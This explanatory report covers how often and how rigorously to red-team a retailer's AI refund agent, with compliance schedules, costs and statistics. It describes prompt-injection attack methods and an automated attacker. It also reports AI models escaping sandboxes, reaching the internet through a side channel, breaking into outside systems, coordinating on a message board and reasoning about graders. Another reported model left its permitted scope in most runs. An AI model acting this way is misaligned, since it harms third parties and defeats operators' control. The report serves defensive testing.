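HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, has a certification for deployed AI systems, and Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* advises companies that run AI agents. The FedRAMP and payment-card rules cover computer systems more generally.

| Scheme | Scheduled testing | Testing after changes | Who has to follow it |
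|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Security tests such as AI red teaming at least yearly, and a review of threats at least every six months | Before new models and before new or significantly changed infrastructure | Providers of AI systems that want the certificate |
| Microsoft | Quarterly for high-risk agents, every six months for lower-risk ones | After significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection | Nobody, since it is advice |
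| FedRAMP | Checks every 7 days to 3 months on parts likely to drift from their intended state | Automatic checks on samples of new or significantly changed parts | Cloud services with FedRAMP certification |
| Payment cards | Penetration tests at least yearly, scans at least every three months | Both again after a significant change | Businesses that card companies or their banks require to comply |

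The intervals look inconsistent partly because the activities differ. A vulnerability scan is a program that looks for faults and can run overnight at little cost. A penetration test takes skilled people much longer. The PCI Security Standards Council's *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"?* explains that the scan after a significant change is in addition to the quarterly ones. For the refund agent, the automated regression suite is closest to a scan, and an attack by experts is closest to a penetration test.

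FedRAMP used to be a good precedent for monthly testing, because its older process had cloud providers share vulnerability scan results at least once a month. In a June 2026 notice, however, FedRAMP said that monthly scanning, which most certified services still followed, was insufficient. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, but a service that is not ready can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan. Doubleday, in *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI*, describes the change as a response to hackers who use AI to attack unpatched software faster. The new detection intervals vary with the class of certification and with how likely a part of the service is to drift, and most are recommendations. Providers must treat any failure in their detection process as a vulnerability.

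The retailer could add a new payment tool without triggering a security test under HITRUST's requirement, because the tool is not a new model and may not count as infrastructure. An organisation can also earn the HITRUST certificate without fully meeting every requirement. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the wider security assessment it belongs to. An insurer that sees one should still ask for the date and scope of the last test.

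Microsoft recommends basing the interval on how risky an agent is and how often it changes, and adding new attacks to each round. It suggests quarterly tests as a reasonable starting point but gives no data to support that interval. It also sells software that schedules such tests. AIUC's standard requires tests at least every three months. None of the four schemes in the table calls for a monthly adversarial test of an AI agent, so the retailer would need its own reasons to run one.

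### Legal duties

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York also regulate these companies but do not require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider trend and compares the audits with those under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

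The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

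The Act also requires a large frontier developer to review its safety framework at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A new or substantially modified model requires a new public report, so the law combines fixed intervals with a change trigger, much as the technical schemes do.

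None of this binds the retailer, which trains no models. Its model provider may have to comply, but the resulting audit would reveal little about refund fraud, because the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's requirements on catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The payment-card rules are more relevant to the retailer, but they apply to it through the card companies and banks it deals with.

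### A layered schedule and its cost

The retailer does not have to choose a single interval. It can run cheap tests often and expensive ones less often:

- **At each release,** the retailer's engineers run the regression suite and any attacks that the change calls for. A failed test delays the release.
- **Every month,** the retailer's staff run an automated attacker that adapts to the agent's replies, try some new tricks by hand and retest recent repairs.
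- **Every quarter,** independent testers spend several days trying to steal refunds and personal data in ways the retailer has not thought of.
- **Every year,** an auditor checks whether the tests took place, who decided which changes were material and whether anybody fixed the faults. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* also call for independent assessments at least annually.

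Combining monthly and quarterly tests helps most with subtle vulnerabilities. If the monthly round has only a 10% chance of finding one, the mean time to discovery is 9.5 months. Replacing every third round with a test that has a 90% chance cuts the mean to about 1.6 months, and the quarterly test accounts for most of that reduction. The monthly round is more useful against simple new tricks, which it can catch weeks before the quarterly test would.

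Whether the monthly round pays for itself depends on how much a vulnerability costs while it lasts. In this hypothetical example, one round costs $5,000, two new vulnerabilities appear each year, and *d* is 0.5. The totals below are the cost of the tests plus the expected losses from theft before discovery.

| Interval | Cost of tests per year | Total if each vulnerability loses $10,000 a month | Total if each loses $2,000 a month |
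|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $60,000 | $90,000 | $66,000 |
| Quarterly | $20,000 | $110,000 | $38,000 |
| Yearly | $5,000 | $365,000 | $77,000 |

If thefts cost $10,000 a month (50 thefts of $200), monthly tests are the cheapest choice. If they cost $2,000 a month, quarterly tests are cheapest by a wide margin. The calculation leaves out leaked addresses, lawsuits and any effect on insurance, which are all reasons to test more often. Staff time spent sorting through false alarms is also left out, and it is a reason to test less often.

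The retailer could also reduce the loss from each vulnerability, for example by requiring a person to approve any refund to a new card. Fraudsters might then take much less each month through weaknesses the retailer hasn't found yet, and a monthly round of testing would be harder to justify. A small retailer with a low cap and few conversations could reasonably keep the release tests, which cost little once the regression suite exists, and hire outside testers every six months, as Microsoft suggests for lower-risk agents.

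## How to run a monthly round of probing

Suppose the retailer's staff run the monthly round themselves and attack the refund agent 1,200 times each round. They prepare in the first week, carry out the attacks in the second, and grade and report the results in the third. In the fourth week, they retest whatever the engineers have repaired by then.

### Permission and safety limits

Before testing begins, the retailer signs a page naming the systems that testers may attack, the accounts they may use and the dates. The systems include a test copy of the agent and the dummy tools connected to it, but not the live payment system, the delivery company or real customers. The model provider should also agree in writing, because its abuse team may mistake the testers for fraudsters and suspend the retailer's account.

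The page also has to limit the testing software, which can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped from the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

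The tests gave the models no good way to stop. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern on a tiny scale. Beam, a downloadable model from the company Reflection, stayed within its permitted scope in all five runs of a hacking exercise when it could finish without leaving that scope. When it could finish only by leaving the scope, it left in four of five runs. The retailer should therefore cap the number of attempts and accept "no attack found" as a valid result.

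OpenAI had blocked internet access for some tasks but let the test computers install software through an internal service, and the models used that service to get online. The retailer's test copy should connect only to the model provider, a copy of the order database and a dummy payment tool. Somebody should check that none of these connections gives access to anything else.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests. One of its teams noticed warning signs in late May, but the alert that started the main investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public. OpenAI was not monitoring its models' written reasoning during these tests, and it estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the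 alarm is false. The retailer could set its software to halt the round whenever the attacker contacts an unlisted address or reaches a real customer's record. It could also name a person who can halt the round for any other reason.

The retailer's own attacker is less dangerous, since it mostly writes chat messages. But if a payment tool is wrongly connected, test attacks could trigger real refunds. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which evaluated AI agents in simulated attacks on computer networks, also concludes that experts should keep control of what such agents may attack.

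### Recording the configuration

The testers next write down exactly what they are about to attack. The model's name alone is not enough. An outsider who wanted to repeat the round would need:

- the model's dated version, its settings and any configuration code the provider attaches to replies
- the agent's instructions, returns policy, tools, permissions and safeguards, with a hash of each file
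- the contents of the test accounts and order database at the start
- who or what attacked, including the version of any attacking model, what the attacker could see and how many attempts it had
- the full conversation for each attempt, with any planted text, the tool calls, their results and the time
- the rule for success, the version of the grading software, the grade and any correction by a person
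- every attempt left out of the results, and why

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) gives a short example of part of such a record. Its specification for one set of prompt-injection tests states where the attacker may plant text, what the attacker can see, what only the evaluator can see and what counts as success. But it identifies the software to run by the label "latest", which may point to a different version next month. For its own prompt-injection tests, Reflection specified one exact version of the software that runs the agent.

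The record also has to define an attempt, because the success rate depends on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people tried an attack as often as they liked and then submitted the promising ones for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. In the retailer's round, an attempt is one whole conversation, however many messages it takes.

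An outsider who repeats the round from a complete record will not get identical replies, but can check whether the attacks succeed about as often as they did the first time, as long as the provider still offers that version of the model.

### Listing the harms

The testers then list what the agent must never do. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a company settle this before it builds a system, with help from legal and policy staff and experts in the field as well as engineers. The retailer's testers can ask the fraud team which lies customers already tell and the customer service team which honest claims look suspicious.

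The refund agent's list might have eight entries, such as refunding goods the customer keeps, refunding one order twice, revealing another customer's address and obeying instructions hidden in a photograph. For each entry, the testers need a written rule for what counts as a successful attack before they make the first attempt. A double refund could count if the payment log shows two refunds for the same item. Without a rule, the testers might decide afterwards that an embarrassing result did not count.

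### Dividing the 1,200 attempts

The split below is a judgement that the retailer should revise as it learns which part finds the most.

| Part of the round | Attempts | How the testers use them |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 300 | 60 past attacks, five times each |
| Newly published attack types | 300 | 10 new types, each adapted to six harms and tried five times |
| Open-ended exploration | 600 | An automated attacker makes 120 attempts at each of four harms, and people make another 120 |

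The testers run each past attack several times because an attack that worked once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. A single run has a 50% chance of missing an attack that works half the time, while five runs have only a 3% chance. If the retailer dropped the regression suite, an old weakness could return unnoticed after an update, and the retailer would lose the only part of the round that stays similar enough to compare from month to month.

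The new attack types matter because fraudsters can read about them too. In one template from the competition, the attacker claimed that the model was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes in wording, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. A retailer that skipped this part of the round would test for such an attack only if its explorers thought of it themselves.

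When testers don't have time to try every new attack, they should start with those that beat the most resistant models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

Exploration gets half the attempts because fixed attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. Reflection planted one fixed message in content that Beam read while doing other tasks. The message succeeded in 3.1% of 949 attempts in one set of tests and 3.6% of 560 in another. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker learned from its failures and found a working prompt injection in most scenarios, with up to 200 tries at each. The scenarios and software differed too, so adaptation may not account for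 the whole gap.

An adaptive attacker needs enough tries to learn. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search that succeeded typically took 13 to 110 tries to find its first working attack, depending on the model and the defence. Searches usually gained little after 100 to 200 tries. Spreading the 480 automated attempts over all eight harms would leave only 60 for each, so the retailer does better to attack four harms in June, with 120 attempts each, and the other four in July.

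The human explorers can look for schemes that depend on how the business works, such as claiming a refund just before a courier updates the delivery record. Without exploration, the retailer would learn only whether known attacks still worked.

The testers also send about 200 honest requests, which do not count towards the 1,200. In one set of Reflection's tests, the fixed message succeeded only 4.6% of the time against a model called Nemotron 3 Ultra. But that model completed just 22% of the ordinary tasks in the set when nobody was attacking it, so the attack's low success rate partly reflected how little the model did.

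### Running the attempts

The retailer invents about 40 customers with believable names and order histories. Each has a unique address, so software can search the agent's replies for leaks. The dummy payment tool records refunds without sending money. After every attempt, software restores the account to its starting state. Otherwise a refund recorded in one attempt could make the next claim look like a duplicate, and the agent would get credit for refusing it.

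Testers should mix the three kinds of attack throughout the week. If they ran the whole regression suite on Monday and the provider changed the model on Tuesday, the regression results and the other results would come from different systems.

They should also log technical faults separately from failed attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into the same deliberately weak computer system. The testing software did not retry when the service behind Claude, one of the attacking models, was overloaded, which made Claude look less effective than it was. A similar fault in the retailer's round would make the refund agent look safer, because an attack that never reached the agent would count as one it had resisted.

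### Grading and checking the grades

Software can grade many attempts by checking their outcomes. The payment log shows whether a refund went out, and a text search shows whether an address leaked. A broken promise is harder to detect because the agent might write "I'll make sure you get your money back" without calling any tool.

Dziemian and colleagues used both kinds of grading. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. In most scenarios an attack had to pass both. They set the pass mark at 7 based on experience in earlier competitions, not on tests of this set of attacks.

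People need to check a grader like this before anyone relies on it. For a separate test of how Beam handled harmful requests, three people each labelled 600 model replies, for example as answered or refused. The AI grader agreed with the majority 91.5% of the time. If the retailer's grader disagreed with people as often, it would do so on about 100 of the 1,200 grades, which may be more than the number of successful attacks. The three people also disagreed with one another at times. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.6 with the full set of labels and 0.8 after Reflection merged two similar ones, so the retailer should probably use few categories.

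Suppose the software marks 60 of 1,200 attempts as successes. Two staff members independently read all 60 and a random 100 of the other 1,140. If they find two missed successes among the 100, there are probably about 23 among the 1,140, though a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. Reading only the 60 would correct false alarms but wouldn't find any missed successes.

### Reporting and scheduling retests

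The report gives the number of attempts and successes for each harm, the kind of attacker and the worst thing that happened. It includes near misses, such as an attempted $900 refund that the payment software blocked. It should also list the harms that nobody tested for that month, because a reader may otherwise assume that the system passed.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that testing is only a performance if nobody tracks the problems, fixes the important ones and verifies that the fixes cause no new trouble. Each finding therefore gets an owner and a retest date. In the retest, the testers repeat the original attack and several reworded versions, then check whether the agent now refuses honest requests of the same type. They add the attack to the regression suite whether or not the fix worked. When the suite outgrows its 300 attempts, they can merge near-duplicates and run some of the old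 attacks only every quarter.

### Automated attackers, human teams, competitions and bounties

The retailer can get attacks from several sources besides its own staff. OpenAI built one of the most ambitious automated attackers to test the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it works:

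1. A language model proposes text to plant in a web page or email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that text and returns everything the agent did, including its hidden reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. Training rewards the attacker when its attacks succeed, so it improves over time.

The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Some led the agent through dozens of harmful steps. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and released the update to all users. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the retraining helped. The retailer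 could copy the cycle of proposing and revising attacks, but it cannot see all the hidden reasoning of a model it bought.

Model fees for automated attacks are low. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports that an automated search for jailbreaks cost $116 and took about 15 hours. More than half of the money went to grading, because three AI judges read every reply. Trying the finished attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. At these prices, staff time would account for most of the $5,000 assumed earlier for a monthly round.

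Using AI instead of human testers can save less than it appears to. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), one version of an AI system cost $18 an hour to run and another cost $59, though the cheaper one found about as many flaws. The average US penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour, but a client would pay more. The study covered ordinary network testing, and the AI systems could not operate programs that need a mouse and a screen.

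The evidence on whether people or software attack better is mixed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which argues for automation, cites a study of 214,271 attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group did better than software, but the group had hundreds of members. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best beat the software by 75% to 69%, and the other two did worse than it. A very good human tester may therefore add much more than an average one, who may add little.

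Public competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a set of AI systems. Dziemian and colleagues describe one with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool, which works out to less than $5 per successful attack. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier month-long challenge was larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, with over 60,000 successes. Gray Swan puts the challenge's prize pool at $171,800. Prizes are still rising, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026.

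These sums leave out the cost of building the scenarios, running the models and judging the entries. The attackers also had advantages that fraudsters usually lack, such as seeing the conversation their text would be inserted into. For the retailer, competitions are mainly a source of new attack types.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a flaw. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI opened one in March 2026 that covers ways to hijack its agents but excludes jailbreaks. People generally report only the attacks that worked, so a bounty cannot produce an attack success rate. The retailer would also have to give the public a test copy of its agent or invite strangers to attack the live one, which pays out real money.

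| Source of attacks | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Many variations on a trick | Schemes that depend on how the business works | Often $100 or so in model fees, plus staff time |
| Specialist team | Schemes that combine the agent with other processes | Whatever it has no time to try | At least $60 an hour for each person |
| Public competition | Attack types that work on many models | Flaws in the retailer's own rules and tools | $40,000 to $300,000 in prizes, usually shared by sponsors |
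| Bug bounty | Serious flaws that nobody inside thought of | How often attacks fail | A payment for each accepted report |

An automated attacker and one or two inventive employees are probably enough for the monthly round. The retailer can save the specialist team for the quarterly test.

### How a round goes wrong

The test copy may differ from the live agent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than a hundredfold. The test without those safeguards had in effect measured a different system. A copy with an extra filter or a missing tool is more dangerous for the retailer, because it makes the live agent look safer than it is. To check for differences, the testers can compare the hashes of the two sets of instructions, send the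 same 50 honest requests to both and see whether the answers differ, and try a few harmless attacks on the live agent from the retailer's own accounts.

Engineers may also tune the safeguards to the test. Reflection added a short instruction telling Beam to ignore commands in the content it reads, and the fixed message then succeeded 0.3% of the time in one set of tests and never in the other. Reflection cautions that this measures resistance to one attack, not to attackers who adapt. At the retailer, the sign would be that the regression suite's success rate falls to zero while exploratory attacks succeed as often as before. Keeping a third of the suite secret from the engineers makes this easier to spot. OpenAI's browser agent needs a similar check because OpenAI trains it against its own automated attacker, and good results against that attacker may not carry over to others.

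An automated grader can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one. Nasr and colleagues found that the automatic check in their competition sometimes failed, and had people rule on appeals. They also checked by hand that their successful attacks had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. If the success rate changes suddenly on the day somebody updates the grader, the update is probably the cause. The retailer can keep 50 old conversations with agreed grades and test each new version of the grader on them before using it.

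Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Many of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case thought about how the grader worked. Most already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check their method. Some had read public code suggesting this and shared it on the message board, and in many cases the models kept hacking as a result. OpenAI's version had no such check. The case shows that models can adapt their behaviour to a grader they imagine, but not that a refund agent behaves better when it suspects a test. The retailer can check for this by running the same attack from an account named "Test User 7" and from a believable customer account. If the agent fails less often with the obvious test account, the round probably understates the risk.

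Finally, the testers may have a stake in the result. An engineer wants the release to go ahead, and an outside firm wants another contract. Gray Swan sells protective software as well as tests. Dziemian's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models the competition tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour a company. Meta's model did worse than the other two companies' models.

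A stake in the outcome does not make a result false, but the retailer should be suspicious if the success rule changes after the attacks, attempts are missing from the total without explanation, or the tester will not share the conversations. The retailer can ask someone with no stake to choose 30 of the 1,200 attempts at random and repeat them from the record.

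## What a month's results can and cannot show

Suppose 24 of the 1,200 monthly attacks on the retailer's refund agent succeed in June and 48 succeed in July. The attack success rate has doubled, from 2% to 4%. The agent may have become easier to cheat, or the testers may have been lucky in July, tried harder or counted successes differently. An insurer that used test scores to set prices, as Trout and colleagues urge, would have to decide whether the agent had really become easier to cheat.

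### What the percentage counts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a published attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The attacker may have had hundreds of tries at each goal. The paper cites an earlier study that compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% got 392 replies to each harmful request and used the most promising one, while the other method got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies will include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

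Repeating plain requests can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with settings that made the replies unusually varied. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a published comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

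*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every try works, so the success rate falls as the number of tries rises. An attack with a 50% chance of working on each try would score 97% over five tries if one success is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed.

Comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts can even make the more resistant model look worse. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes Anthropic's results for two models. With one attempt, prompt injections succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%. Opus 5 did better on both measures, but a seller could make it look four times as vulnerable by comparing its 15-attempt rate of 2.0%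 with the older model's one-attempt rate of 0.5%.

The results depend as much on the setting. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The grader's mistakes also affect the rate a tester reports. On average, the reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of real successes the grader catches, plus the rate of failed attacks multiplied by the share it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two systems that each fail 50% of the time. A grader that is 80% accurate on both could still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

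When few attacks succeed, false alarms cause most of the error in the reported failure rate. Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate stays at 2% and the grader catches 90% of real successes. If the grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate will be about 2.8%. If an update to the grader raises that share to 3%, the reported rate will be about 4.7%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The 50 old conversations that the retailer keeps for testing graders would be too few to reveal such a small change, so the retailer should regrade all of June's conversations with July's grader before comparing the months.

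Grading also depends on whether the attacks ask for anything forbidden. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any provider's rules. At the retailer, a tester's invented story might describe a valid claim. Paying it would be correct, so the attempt should not count as a successful attack.

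A usable report would therefore state that in 48 of July's 1,200 test conversations, the agent paid a forbidden refund, revealed another customer's data or caused another listed harm. It would also state what the attackers could see and how many conversations they had for each harm.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose all 1,200 attacks fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that works once in 5,000 tries would probably not succeed in 1,200. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

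The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the agent fails with probability *p* each time. The upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%, and when *p* is small, that value is about 3/*n*. With 1,200 attempts, the bound is 0.25%. If the failure rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such rounds would produce at least one failure.

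The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical of a larger group, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of that group in which an attack would succeed. The result is very good, but 129 scenarios cannot show that the problem is solved.

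The bound also gets looser when testers divide a suite into categories. If a suite had 5,835 attempts, the number in the ElevenLabs announcement, and none succeeded, the overall bound would be 0.05%. If those attempts were split equally among 14 categories, each category would have only about 417 attempts and a bound of 0.7%. To be 95% confident about all 14 categories at once, a buyer would have to accept a bound of about 1.35% for each. This example is hypothetical and doesn't describe any company's results.

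The assumption most likely to fail is that the attempts are independent. The retailer's regression suite makes 300 attempts by running 60 attacks five times each. If each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and a clean result supports an upper bound on the success rate of 5% (3/60) rather than 1% (3/300). The correct bound is probably somewhere between the two.

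### Comparing June with July

To check whether the rise from 24 successes to 48 could be luck, the retailer can calculate how likely a rise at least that large would be if nothing had changed.

1. Combine the months. There were 72 successes in 2,400 attempts, or 3%.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two such months: √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/1,200 + 1/1,200)), or about 0.7 percentage points.
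3. Divide the actual difference of 2 points by 0.7. The result, called *z*, is about 2.9.

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about four times in 1,000. People usually treat a *z* above 1.96 as unlikely to be chance, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed.

With a quarter of the attempts, the same percentages would be much weaker evidence. If 6 of 300 attacks succeeded in June and 12 of 300 in July, *z* would be about 1.4, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. The retailer would have too few attempts to tell whether the agent had become worse.

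Before the round, the retailer can work out how many attempts it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, it needs about 1,140 attempts in each month, so a round of 1,200 is about the right size. With 300 a month, the chance drops to about 30%. Rarer failures need far more attempts, and an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% would take about 11,700 a month.

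These figures again assume independent attempts. If the 1,200 attempts came in groups of five similar ones, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry only as much information as 400 independent attempts. The *z* for June and July would then drop from 2.9 to about 1.7. Automated attackers make the problem worse because they repeat what works. If an attacker found one lie that worked and used it 24 more times, the whole increase would come from a single discovery. The report should therefore give the number of distinct weaknesses as well as the number of successes.

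Testers also get false alarms when they compare every category separately. The refund agent has eight harms on its list. If nothing has changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 34% chance that at least one harm will appear to have changed. With 14 categories, the chance is 51%. Over a year of monthly rounds, the retailer could expect about five false alarms across its eight harms.

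One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by eight. Each harm is then tested at about 0.6%, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. But each harm gets only a fraction of the 1,200 attempts, so a threshold this strict would miss many real changes. The retailer would often do better to run several hundred fresh attempts on any harm with a suspicious result. It should judge the fresh attempts alone, because it chose that harm for its unusual result. If a tester obtains a stranger's address, the retailer should fix the weakness without delay, even if the trend is not statistically significant.

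### What happens when attackers keep trying

A fraudster who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So a low success rate per try can be misleading if the agent allows many tries.

Published results show that repeated attempts help attackers, but less than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that model, and the other figures in the table come from VentureBeat and Schneier on Security.

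| Model | Success with one try | Success with more tries | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

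The predictions are too high because some targets are much harder than others. If half of the refund agent's tasks are immune to a certain attack and the other half fail 2% of the time, the average chance of failure per try is 1%, but 100 tries at each task would break only 43% of them. In the extreme case, where 1% of tasks always fail and the rest never do, further tries break no more tasks than the first.

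Tries can also depend on one another, since a person who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. The retailer can limit the number of tries by locking an account after five suspicious conversations. With a 1% chance per try, at least one of five independent tries succeeds 4.9% of the time, although a fraudster may have more than one account.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict the success rate of attacks over many tries from results over fewer tries. The method assumes that the chance of success varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests the model still resists after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion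 to *N* to the power −*a*, where *a* describes how many requests are very hard to break. If *a* is 0.3, that share roughly halves with every tenfold increase in tries, so a model that resists 80% of requests after 100 tries would resist about 40% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attacker against two models. From 100 tries at each request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that each request's observed success rate was its true rate, had a mean error of 12 points, partly because it predicted that any request that failed in all 100 tries would never succeed. They also found that the ranking of attackers can change as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters did worse than a trained attacker on the first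 try but had overtaken it by the 15th.

The prediction applies only to the same attacker, model, grader and set of requests. Its error rose to 2.9 points with only 40 requests, so the retailer's eight harms would be far too few unless it broke them into many specific goals. When it can, the retailer should also run the number of tries that matters to it, such as 100, and measure the result instead of relying on the formula.

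### Why test attacks are not a sample of real ones

The retailer's testers choose attacks they know about or can invent. They cannot sample at random, as a pollster samples voters from a list, because nobody has a list of the frauds that people will attempt next month. A margin of error therefore covers only chance variation in the results of those attacks, not the possibility that fraudsters will do something else.

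The failure rate in use also differs from the rate in a test because it depends on the share of conversations that are attacks. If all of the agent's 200,000 monthly conversations were attacks like those in the test, a rate of 0.25% would mean 500 failures a month. If only 1% were, it would mean five. The retailer can estimate this share from its monitoring, but the estimate will leave out frauds it never detects. The share may also jump once somebody publishes a method that works.

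Test results can also be too pessimistic. Testers may spend hours on schemes that no thief would bother with for $200. The monthly rate is therefore better for tracking one agent under one kind of attack than for predicting how many thefts will occur.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures might happen once in a million conversations, so the retailer would see one every five months on average and almost never see one in a round of 1,200 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to predict such failures before they happen. They relied on the fact that a model's replies vary, so a query that failed to produce harm in a test may still have a small chance of doing so. Their method works as follows:

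1. Collect a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure the probability *p* that each query produces the harmful behaviour, even if *p* is tiny.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as the query becomes more dangerous.
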